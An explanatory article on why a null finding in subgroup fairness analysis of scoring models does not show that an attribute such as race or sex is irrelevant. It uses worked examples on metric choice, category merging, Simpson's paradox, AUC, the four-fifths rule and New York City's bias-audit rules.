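# Limits of subgroup-based fairness analysis: why finding no difference between coarse groups does not show that an attribute is irrelevant

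## What a subgroup fairness analysis compares and what a null finding says

A subgroup fairness analysis checks whether a model treats groups of people alike. The analyst sorts people by an attribute such as race, age, gender or skin tone, computes the same quantity for each group (for example, how often the model selects its members or is wrong about them), and compares the results. The models usually score or sort people, for example by screening job applicants, estimating which patients will fall ill again, or predicting who will repay a loan.

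*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "disaggregated evaluation" for breaking down a model's results by group, and gives an example of how overall accuracy can hide failure on one group. Suppose a test set contains 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and a model is correct for everyone in A but no one in B. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for group B is zero. One study the paper cites used such a breakdown to find that five commercial speech-recognition systems made far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a similar breakdown, by race, gender and age, for clinical trials.

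A null finding is a result that shows no gap between the groups. People tend to summarize it as "race made no difference" or "age doesn't matter." Such a summary can express at least four different claims, and a standard analysis tests only the weakest of them.

### The procedure

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) describe what they call the standard approach, which is to split the data by group and compute everything separately for each one. This takes the analyst four steps.

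1. Choose an attribute, such as sex.
2. Choose a grouping (also called a partition), which is a rule that puts every person into exactly one group, such as "male" or "female".
3. Choose a metric and compute it for each group, using only that group's members.
4. Compare the groups with one another, or each group with everyone.

A subgroup fairness analysis usually checks whether a metric has nearly the same value in each group as in the whole data set. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a large family of definitions count a model as fair if |m(G) − m(all)| < ε for every group G, where m(G) is the metric in group G, m(all) is the metric in the whole data set, and ε is some small margin.

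New York City law requires a version of this comparison. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) specified the calculation. The auditor works out the share of applicants the tool selected in each sex and race/ethnicity category, then divides each share by the highest one to get the category's impact ratio. In the worked example from the city's rules (hosted by American Legal Publishing), the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. An employer who read that audit would probably say that sex made no difference.

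### Two choices that come before any statistics

The attribute to test and the grouping to use are both fixed before anyone computes a rate, and the analyst often has little say in either.

A subgroup analysis can compare groups only by attributes recorded in the data. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 36 tabular data sets used in fairness research and 142 publications that drew on them. None of the data sets recorded religion, belief or opinion. Three recorded something about disability or health, but no publication used it as a protected attribute. The lack of a reported gap between religious groups in this literature therefore shows only that the data could not be used to test for one.

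Analysts often take their groups from an existing form or data set. New York's rule uses the categories in the EEO Component 1 report, which employers file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Researchers do this too. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) reviews 60 papers from the field's leading conference. Of these, 24 used specific racial categories, in 14 different schemes, and only 9 of the 24 gave any reason for their choice. One paper's reason was that the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had organised its records that way. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) points out that in such cases whoever curated the data chose the categories before the researchers used it.

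The categories on forms also change. People of Middle Eastern and North African descent have long counted as White in US data, and Mickel notes that analysts who use those categories cannot see whether a model works badly for this group. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the federal standard, added a separate category for them (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). The standard now has seven minimum categories, which OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* calls "socio-political constructs". NPR reported in 2025 that Trump administration officials were considering dropping the new categories, which were still in effect. An auditor who compares White applicants with everyone else will therefore compare different sets of people depending on which edition of the form the applicants filled in,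 even if the model is the same.

Researchers also reduce the number of categories in the data they use. COMPAS, a data set of criminal risk scores from Broward County, Florida, has six race categories. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 publications handled them. One publication kept all six, 38 dropped some, and 20 merged some. In total, 53 of the 59 publications ended up with two groups.

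These decisions can change which model looks fair. Simson and colleagues found seven versions of a Portuguese bank's telemarketing data set across nine publications. The versions differed in which release of the data they used, which attribute they treated as protected, and how they grouped it. Simson and colleagues rebuilt each version and ranked 13 models under it. The models' rankings by predictive performance agreed fairly well across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but their rankings by fairness had an average correlation of 0.04, which is close to no agreement. Because several things varied at once, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the grouping, but it does show that a fairness result may mean little without a full account of the choices behind it.

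### The metrics

Metrics differ mainly in which people they count. In a hypothetical example, a hospital refers patients to a care programme if a model predicts they will return to hospital within 30 days, and each of two groups has 100 patients. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, here the share who return in that time.

| Quantity | What it measures | Group A | Group B |
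|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Patients who return | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Selection rate | Patients whom the model refers | 28 of 100 (28%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |
| True positive rate | Among those who return, the share whom the model refers | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| False negative rate | Among those who return, the share whom the model misses | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
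| False positive rate | Among those who do not return, the share whom the model refers | 16 of 80 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |

Fairness criteria require one or more of these numbers to match across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. The hospital model fails it, at 28% against 36%, and the New York hiring tool nearly meets it, at 48% against 47%. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity does not ensure fairness, because a firm could satisfy it while accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages accepted matched.

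They propose equalized odds instead, which requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. The hospital model passes, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group. The example model in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) fails both requirements, with true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4.

Calibration concerns a model's scores before anyone applies a cut-off. A model is calibrated for a group if its scores match the observed frequencies, so 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 should return. Suppose 50 patients in each group have that score, and 15 return in group A but 25 in group B. At that score, the model is calibrated for A but understates the risk for B, where 50% return.

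The same 200 patients yield a null finding on equalized odds but a gap of eight percentage points on demographic parity. The gap is larger still in the share of referrals that turn out to be right, which is 12 of 28 (43%) in group A and 24 of 36 (67%) in group B. The difference in base rates is enough on its own to make these metrics disagree. A finding of "no difference" therefore applies only to the metric used, and a report that omits the metric is incomplete.

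### Four claims that "no difference" can express

Someone who reports that an attribute made no difference may mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. The analyst detected no gap between these groups in this sample.
2. There is no gap between these groups in the population.
3. The model's treatment does not vary with the attribute under any grouping.
4. The concept that the attribute is meant to capture is irrelevant to whether the model is fair.

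The four-step procedure produces a handful of numbers from one data set, with one grouping and one metric. That is evidence about claim 1.

Claim 2 is about the population, so the analyst needs further evidence that the sample represents that population and is large enough to rule out any gap that would matter. If the 2,571 applicants in the New York example were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in selection rates would run from about 5 percentage points in men's favour to about 3 points in women's. The audit is therefore compatible with equal selection rates and with a modest advantage for either sex. The applicants are also not a random sample of any one employer's candidates, because the vendor pooled historical data from several employers.

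Some evaluations take this step. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), on software that helps decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment in advance, sets a tolerance of plus or minus 5 percentage points and requires an 80% chance of detecting a disparity of that size before concluding that no meaningful disparity exists. The New York figures would just fit inside a 5-point band but not a 3-point one. Other audits can reliably detect only large gaps. In *KAISEN* (2026), which covers clinical risk models, the age gap of 0.113 was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases, but the smallest gap that the data could reliably reveal was 0.329. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a group "unresolved", which seems a better word than "equal".

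To support claim 3, the analyst must also compare the finest groups that the attribute allows, and groups formed by combining that attribute with others. If every fine group has a selection rate of 48%, any merger of those groups also has a rate of 48%. But equal rates between merged groups do not guarantee equal rates between the fine groups, because differences inside a merged group can average out. The six race categories in COMPAS can be partitioned in 203 ways, including the one that puts everybody together, and a comparison of two merged groups examines only one of them. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) notes that equal results for race and for sex, each taken alone, also do not guarantee equal results for groups such as Black women.

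Average performance on a metric can also be equal across groups even when the scores and outcomes, taken together, depend on group membership (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

**From the recorded attribute to the concept.** To reach claim 4, the analyst must also argue that the recorded label captures the concept, that the data measure the outcome properly, and that fairness in this setting consists in the absence of gaps between groups. Neither the table of results nor more rows in the data set can establish these points. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that race is a structural and relational phenomenon, and that treating it as a fixed attribute of a person misdescribes it. Pfohl and colleagues locate fairness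 in how a policy that relies on the model affects people's outcomes, not in the model by itself.

Hardt and colleagues showed that a model can use a protected attribute and still produce a null finding. They describe two situations, each with a score that satisfies equalized odds. In the first, the score is a single feature, such as an insurance applicant's driving record, which is related to the attribute only through the outcome. The model never uses the attribute. In the second, the outcome depends on a feature such as income, which differs between the groups, and the score is that feature minus the attribute, coded as +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Two people whose income feature equals 2 therefore receive scores of 1 and 3 if they belong to different groups. Outcomes, attributes and scores have the same joint distribution in both situations, so any test that relies only on those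 three quantities must give the same result for both models. To tell the models apart, an analyst has to know what the features mean and how they came to be related to the attribute.

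## How equal group averages can hide unequal treatment

Averaging over another characteristic, such as income, can hide a difference between the groups, just as differences inside a merged group can average out.

### What a fine grouping guarantees about a coarse one

Suppose a coarse group G consists of fine groups G₁, G₂ and so on. Its rate is

m(G) = w₁m(G₁) + w₂m(G₂) + …

where each weight w is the share of G's members who belong to that fine group. The weights add up to 1. An average cannot lie above the highest number in it or below the lowest, so if every fine group has a selection rate between 46% and 50%, every coarse group does too, and no two coarse groups can differ by more than 4 percentage points.

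The same reasoning applies to definitions of fairness that require every group's rate to lie within a margin ε of the overall rate. The difference between a coarse group's rate and the overall rate is a weighted average of the differences for its fine groups, so if every fine group is within the margin, the coarse group is too.

The weights depend on which people the metric covers. For the selection rate, they are shares of all members, and for the false negative rate, they are shares of the people for whom the outcome occurs. Both metrics are averages over people, so the guarantee holds for both.

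Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, prove a general version. A group's confusion matrix records how often each combination of prediction and true outcome occurs, and a coarse group's matrix is a weighted average of its fine groups' matrices. So if every fine group satisfies a fairness constraint, every coarse group does too, as long as the measure of unfairness is never larger for an average of matrices than for the worst of those matrices. Demographic parity and equality of true positive rates both meet this condition. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves the corresponding result for ratios of rates.

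Equal approval rates for coarse groups do not imply equal rates for the finer groups within them, because different sets of fine rates can have the same average. A group with a 50% approval rate may consist of two halves with rates of 50% each, or of one half with 100% and another with 0%. Rates within a group can vary less when its overall rate is near 0% or 100%. If a lender approves 98% of a group, any half of that group must have a rate of at least 96%, but a finer group containing only 2% of the members could still have a rate of zero.

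### How much variation a coarse comparison misses

In this example, a lender receives 400 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Group A contains two fine groups, A1 and A2. Every fine group within B has a rate of 50%.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| A2 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All of A | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| All of B | 400 | 200 | 50% |

A and B have the same approval rate, but approval rates across the finer groups span 40 percentage points, and an applicant from A1 is more than twice as likely to get a loan as one from A2.

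The law of total variance measures what the coarse comparison leaves out. Take each fine group's distance from the overall rate, square it, and average the squares, counting each group in proportion to its size. The result is the variance across the attribute, and it splits exactly into two terms:

variance across the attribute = variance between coarse groups + average variance within coarse groups

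A fine group's distance from the overall rate is its distance from its coarse group's rate plus the coarse group's distance from the overall rate. Squaring this sum gives the two squared distances and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because, within each coarse group, the fine groups' distances above and below the coarse group's rate cancel.

In the example, half the applicants belong to A1 or A2, whose rates differ from the overall rate of 0.5 by 0.2. The other half belong to B, whose rate is 0.5. The variance of these rates across applicants is therefore half of 0.2², or 0.02. The variance between A and B is zero, so all of it lies within the coarse groups. For a continuous attribute such as age, the total variance is that of the conditional mean curve, which gives the average model output at each value of the attribute.

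A comparison of coarse groups measures only the variation between group averages. Splitting the groups further can turn variation within groups into variation between them, but never the reverse.

In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) prove this for a family of inequality indices that economists use for incomes. They give each person a "benefit" of 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for a wrongly favourable one and 0 for a wrongly unfavourable one. Their index is the variance of these benefits divided by twice the squared mean, so it splits in the same way. They varied the decision threshold of a logistic regression model on the COMPAS data. The index across all individuals reached about 0.6, while the part due to differences between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded about 0.01.

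The total of 0.6 includes every difference between individuals, most of which may have nothing to do with race or gender, so these two figures do not show that the attributes account for much more than the group comparison suggests. In the lending example, each applicant's result is 0 or 1, and the results have a variance of 0.25. Only 0.02 of that variance is across the attribute, and the other 0.23 is among people in the same fine group. An analyst who wants to know whether the attribute matters should therefore compute the total across the finest groups the data allow rather than across individuals.

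Variance can also understate harm to a small group. If 1% of applicants had an approval rate of zero and everyone else had 50%, the variance would be about 0.0025, an eighth of the value in the example, even though the largest gap would be 50 percentage points instead of 40. The range is therefore worth reporting as well.

Training a model to close a coarse gap can increase inequality within the groups. Speicher and colleagues trained classifiers on COMPAS with progressively tighter limits on the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As the limit tightened, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and overall inequality also rose over part of the range. This side effect is at least sometimes avoidable. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports a training method that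 reduced within-group inequality by between 2.6% and about 11% compared with an ordinary classifier. None of the other training methods in that comparison reduced it.

### Metrics that are not averages over people

For some widely used metrics, equality across fine groups does not guarantee equality across coarse groups. The main one is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person for whom the outcome occurs (a positive) than to a random person for whom it does not (a negative). An AUC of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

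AUC is an average over pairs of people, and merging two groups creates pairs that neither group contained. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write the AUC of the merged data as

AUC = Σ wᵢⱼ AUCᵢⱼ

where AUCᵢⱼ compares positives from group i with negatives from group j, and wᵢⱼ is the share of all pairs that are of this kind. The AUCs of the separate groups supply only the terms in which i equals j.

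Four tiny groups are enough to break the guarantee. Each contains one patient who returns to hospital and one who does not.

| Fine group | Score of the patient who returns | Score of the patient who does not | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |

After the merger, A has four pairs, and the model ranks one of them incorrectly because the returning patient in A2 scores 0.4 while the patient in A1 who does not return scores 0.7. A's AUC is therefore 0.75 and B's is 1, even though the fine groups all have the same AUC.

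Merging groups can also raise AUC above its value in every group. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a model to detect cancer in American and British breast scans. Its AUC was 0.838 on the American scans and 0.892 on the British ones, but 0.945 on the two together. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the British screening exams and 0.9% of the American ones, and the model gave British exams higher scores whether or not they showed cancer. AUC compares pairs of exams, one with cancer and one without. In about three quarters of the pairs in the combined test data, the exam with cancer was British and the one without was American, so the model could rank many pairs correctly just by recognising the country.

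*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns that comparing AUC between two groups can mislead, because each group's AUC leaves out pairs made up of a positive from one group and a negative from the other. Two groups can have the same AUC even if the model ranks most positives in one group below the negatives in the other. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) adds that a group's AUC averages the model's performance over many cut-offs, with weights that depend on the group's own scores. Groups with different score distributions therefore get different weights, even if the decision-maker applies a single cut-off to everyone. The paper recommends using the same weights for both groups, and the natural choice is to weight the cut-off actually used.

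The Brier score and log loss avoid the problem because each is an average over people. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, while log loss penalises confident errors more heavily. On both measures, small gaps between fine groups guarantee small gaps between coarse ones.

### Averaging over other characteristics

So far the hidden differences have been between finer values of the attribute itself. A comparison can also miss a difference between the two groups it compares, if the groups differ in some other characteristic that affects the result. In this example, the lender's approval rates depend on income:

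| Group | Low income | High income | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 300 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, yet members of B do 20 points worse than members of A with similar incomes.

The overall approval rates are equal because two effects cancel. B's rate is 20 points lower than A's within each income band, which takes 20 points off B's overall rate. But 75% of B has a high income, compared with 25% of A, and a high income raises the approval rate by 40 points in either group. This 50-point difference in the share with high incomes adds 50% of 40, or 20 points, back to B's overall rate.

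A slightly different income mix would put B ahead overall. If B had 40 people with low incomes and 360 with high incomes, the lender would approve 8 + 216 = 224 of them, or 56%. B would then be 6 points ahead overall but still 20 points behind in each income band. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in the whole data set disappears or reverses within every subgroup. It can occur only if the other characteristic, here income, affects the rate and is distributed differently in the two groups. If A and B had the same income mix, the overall gap would also be 20 points.

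The best-known case is the reverse, in which an apparent gap between group averages disappears in a finer breakdown. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) reports that the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in the autumn of 1973, but women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments it shows. This happened because men and women tended to apply to different departments.

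Cancellation also produces null findings in practice. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. Pooling all contexts shows no such effect, but separating them shows significantly worse results in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, found a similar conflict when checking whether a recommender system shows relevant items from different groups equally often. Comparing items for each user can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them across all users, because items from different groups are relevant to different sets of users.

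A standard remedy is to adjust for the other characteristic by computing the gap within each band and averaging the gaps. This works in the income example, where the gap is 20 points in both bands, but it fails when the gaps have opposite signs. *Black Loans Matter* (Weber, Botros and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical lender that approves 80% of Black applicants of one type and 20% of another, compared with 60% and 40% of white applicants of the same types. If the types are equally common, the overall approval rate is 50% for each race. The adjusted gap is also zero, because the 20-point advantage in one type offsets the 20-point disadvantage in the other. The difference is visible only when the gaps are examined separately. Weber and colleagues suggest that a model could produce this result on its own by using postcodes to favour applicants from wealthy Black neighbourhoods while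 keeping the overall rates equal.

### Why the best possible model can perform unequally

Equal performance across groups, such as equal accuracy, can be misleading for another reason. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor usually performs differently across groups, so a model that performs equally well across groups may be doing worse than it could for one of them.

Their argument uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of how variables influence one another. Each graph contains the features that a model can use, the outcome, and group membership. In some, the features influence the outcome, as smoking influences heart disease. In others, the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Groups can then differ in four basic ways, which can also combine:

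| Type of difference | What differs between groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features | The risk for people with given features |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with given features | The mix of features |
| Label shift | The base rate | The features of people with a given outcome |
| Presentation shift | The features of people with a given outcome | The base rate |

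The best possible predictor gives each person the true probability of the outcome, given the features it uses. Its performance can still differ between groups in all of these settings. Covariate shift is the simplest example. Suppose everyone in group A has a risk of either 10% or 90%, and everyone in group B has a risk of 50%. The best predictor is right 90% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B. It treats people with the same features alike, but B's outcomes are harder to predict, and no model using those features could do better.

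Suppose that another model is right 50% of the time in both groups. An analysis of accuracy would find no difference, but the equal accuracy is a sign of a fault, because the model's predictions for A are 40 points less accurate than they could be.

Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to settings in which accurate prediction for every group serves fairness. They also stress that the problem remains even with unlimited, representative data.

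They propose a weighted evaluation to accompany the ordinary comparison:

1. Choose a control variable, such as the features, the outcome or the model's score.
2. Reweight the whole population so that the control variable has the same distribution as in the group of interest.
3. Compute the metric in the reweighted population.
4. Subtract the result from the group's actual value.

In the income example, the lender approves 35% of all low-income applicants and 65% of all high-income applicants. A quarter of B has a low income, so the reweighted population has an approval rate of 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 65% = 57.5%. B's actual rate is 50%, which is 7.5 points lower. The ordinary comparison found no gap at all. (The difference is smaller than 20 points because the benchmark includes B's own members.)

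Checking whether this difference is zero amounts to a conditional independence test, which checks whether scores and outcomes are unrelated to group membership among people with the same value of the control variable. Controlling for the score tests whether a given score means the same thing in every group. Controlling for the features can test whether group membership carries information about the outcome that the features lack.

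Pfohl and colleagues used California census data to examine whether differences in features explained differences in model performance between racial and ethnic groups. They explained much of the variation when a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, but generally did not when a model predicted whether a person had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group. A table of performance by group could not have shown that the two tasks called for different explanations.

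A null finding from the weighted evaluation also has limits. Under covariate shift, a model that ignores group membership will pass the test that controls for features, however bad its predictions are. If the groups barely overlap in their features, controlling for features will explain away any difference, because almost nobody in one group has a counterpart in the other. And if some people were more likely than others to be included in the data set, both the ordinary and weighted comparisons may be invalid unless the analyst knows how people were selected.

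### Choosing what to hold fixed

Adjusting for a characteristic assumes that it is an acceptable reason for different treatment. Conditional statistical parity makes this assumption explicit by requiring equal selection rates among people who share certain "legitimate" characteristics. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that a characteristic is legitimate only if ethics or law can justify it, which no statistical test can establish. The Berkeley figures roughly satisfy conditional statistical parity, but *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) points out that they do so only if choice of department is treated as an admissible control.

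Controlling for a variable can hide unfair treatment that operates through that variable. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 40% from another. Group A has 300 applicants in the first and 100 in the second, while group B has 100 in the first and 300 in the second. The overall approval rate is 70% for A and 50% for B, but within each neighbourhood the two groups have the same rate. Adjusting for neighbourhood therefore reduces the 20-point gap to zero. If the lender set the lower rate because members of B live in that neighbourhood, the adjustment hides the discrimination.

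So neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted gap is right in every case. An audit that reports both, and gives a reason for each control, at least lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of controls.

### A mortgage audit with two different answers

*Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, by Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), shows how much the apparent importance of race can depend on the method of analysis. They used two methods to analyse 103,481 mortgage applications from the Chicago area in 2023.

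The first was rule mining, which searches for combinations of traits that often occur with denial. It produced three rules, all about high debt relative to income. None included race, sex or ethnicity.

The search could hardly have produced a rule about race. A rule linking traits to denial could qualify only if denied applications with those traits made up at least 10% of all applications. Black applicants made up 15.6% of the data and lenders denied 38.6% of them, so denied Black applicants were about 6% of the total. To reach the threshold, lenders would have had to deny more than 64% of Black applicants. Asian applicants made up only 9.8% of the data, so no rule about them could have qualified even if lenders had denied them all.

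Lenders approved 61.4% of Black applicants and 79.1% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.78.

In their second analysis, Rathod and colleagues sorted applicants into five clusters by income, loan size, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to property value. Within each cluster, they divided each group's approval rate by that of a reference group, such as white applicants or men. Of 45 such ratios, 10 fell below 0.80, the threshold in the US four-fifths rule, and all 10 concerned race. In one cluster, lenders denied 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of white applicants, so the ratio of their approval rates was 0.69.

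Some of the 10 ratios are weak evidence. The lowest, 0.25, comes from a group of 34 people, of whom lenders approved two. Only three of the ratios involve groups of more than 1,000. The clusters are also broad, so applicants in the same cluster may still differ financially. Rathod and colleagues describe the remaining gaps as discrimination, but this is uncertain because the data lack credit scores, which matter a great deal to lenders.

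In one of the three larger comparisons, the overall rates do hide a gap. Across the whole data set, lenders approved 78.4% of Asian applicants and 79.1% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.99. In the cluster with the heaviest debts, they approved 15.2% of Asian applicants and 23.2% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.65.

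## Attributes with many values: merging categories and choosing a comparison

When an attribute has two values, an analyst has one gap to report. With four values there are six gaps, one for each pair of groups, and with 26 there are 325. To report fewer, analysts merge categories, put the remainder into "other", drop the smallest groups, compare every group with a single reference group, or summarise all the gaps in one number. Any of these steps can hide a gap, so that the analysis finds no difference where one exists.

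### An example under the four-fifths rule

US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule to check hiring procedures for adverse impact, meaning a substantial disadvantage to a group, whether or not the employer intended it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

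Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,475 applicants from four groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to R | Ratio to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| P | 300 | 198 | 66% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Q | 150 | 75 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| S | 25 | 8 | 32% | 0.53 | 0.48 |

An analyst who compares R with everyone else merges P, Q and S. The tool selected 281 of those 475 people, or 59.2%, which is 0.99 times the rate for R. An audit with only these two groups would find no difference. When the four groups are kept separate, S fails the rule by a wide margin. Q passes when compared with R, the largest group, but fails when compared with P, the group with the highest rate. The federal rule uses the group with the highest rate for the comparison.

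If R stays separate, there are five ways to group the other three:

| Grouping | Lowest ratio to R | Lowest ratio to the highest group |
|---|---|---|
| R, P, Q, S | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| R, P+Q, S | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| R, P, Q+S | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| R, P+S, Q | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| R, P+Q+S | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The tool's decisions are the same in every row. Merging all three groups gives a pass under either comparison. Merging S with P gives a pass only if R is the reference, because P's high rate offsets S's low one.

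The rule also has weaknesses unrelated to grouping. Because it uses a ratio, it treats rates of 4% and 5% the same as rates of 60% and 75%, although the first pair differs by 1 percentage point and the second by 15. It is lenient when most people succeed. Selection rates of 98% and 80% pass, with a ratio of 0.82, even though the tool rejects one group ten times as often as the other. The rule also ignores sample size. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* shows that the rule can often flag an employer whose applicants all have the same chance of selection, and often miss a real disparity. If the tool had selected four more people from S, that group's ratio to R would have been exactly 0.80, which passes.

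The rule's legal future is uncertain. It is part of a set of federal guidelines on employee selection. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC has said other agencies would remain free to apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review.

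### Merging categories

A merged group's rate is the average of its categories' rates, weighted by size, so the largest categories mostly determine it. In the example, P makes up 63% of the merged group and S makes up 5%. If the tool had rejected every applicant from S, the merged group's rate would have fallen only to 57.5%, which is 0.96 times R's rate.

Many US medical studies put Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders in one category with Asian patients. *How improper aggregation of racial/ethnic groups in research may mask health disparities*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes a study of nearly six million cancer patients that separated them. South, East and Southeast Asian patients survived longer than white patients with nearly every type of cancer. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients did not survive longer than white or Asian patients with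 any type, and did worse with five, including breast and prostate cancer. They made up only 8% of the combined category, so its average would have mainly reflected the Asian patients' survival and made theirs look better than it was.

The same article reports that the death rate from chronic liver disease and cirrhosis is 10 per 100,000 for white people, 18 for Mexicans, 14 for Puerto Ricans and 6.5 for Cubans. A single Hispanic rate would combine two groups above the white rate with one below it.

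Merging can also create a gap where the finer groups have none, when the definition of success depends on the grouping. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, studied software that reconstructs a sharp image from a blurred one. One natural fairness criterion requires that the same share of each group's faces be reconstructed as faces of that group. Suppose that share is 80% for white, South Asian and East Asian faces, and that another 10% of the faces in each Asian group are reconstructed as faces of the other Asian group. If an analyst merges the two Asian groups, those errors count as successes, and the success rate becomes 90% for Asian faces but stays at 80% for white faces.

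Jalal and colleagues prove that software cannot satisfy this criterion under both groupings if South Asian and East Asian faces cannot always be told apart in the blurred images. They also describe another criterion that can hold for every grouping at once. Among people whose blurred images are identical, the mix of groups in the reconstructions must match the mix of groups among those people. Software can meet this criterion without knowing the groups if it draws each reconstruction at random, in proportion to how likely it is given the blurred image.

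### "Other" and excluded categories

The people in an "other" category may have little in common except that no listed category suits them, so who falls into it depends on which categories are listed. For many years the US census asked about Hispanic origin and race in separate questions, and many Latinos answered the race question with "Some other race". Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the resulting data were too imprecise to help much in enforcing anti-discrimination laws.

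People who choose several categories pose a similar problem, because a grouping must put each person into exactly one group. An analyst can put them in a separate category, but then a person who ticks both "Black" and "White" no longer counts towards the result for Black people. Counting that person in both groups avoids this, but the groups then overlap, so the averages in the previous section no longer apply directly.

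Such categories can also change quickly. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9% to 10.2% of the population. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to changes in how it asked the question and processed the answers. The bureau also uses a code list to classify detailed answers, so it merges some of them before an analyst receives the data.

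Other analysts drop small categories, which New York City's bias-audit rules permit within limits. An auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rules take their categories from the federal EEO-1 form, which has seven for race and ethnicity: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and selection rate.

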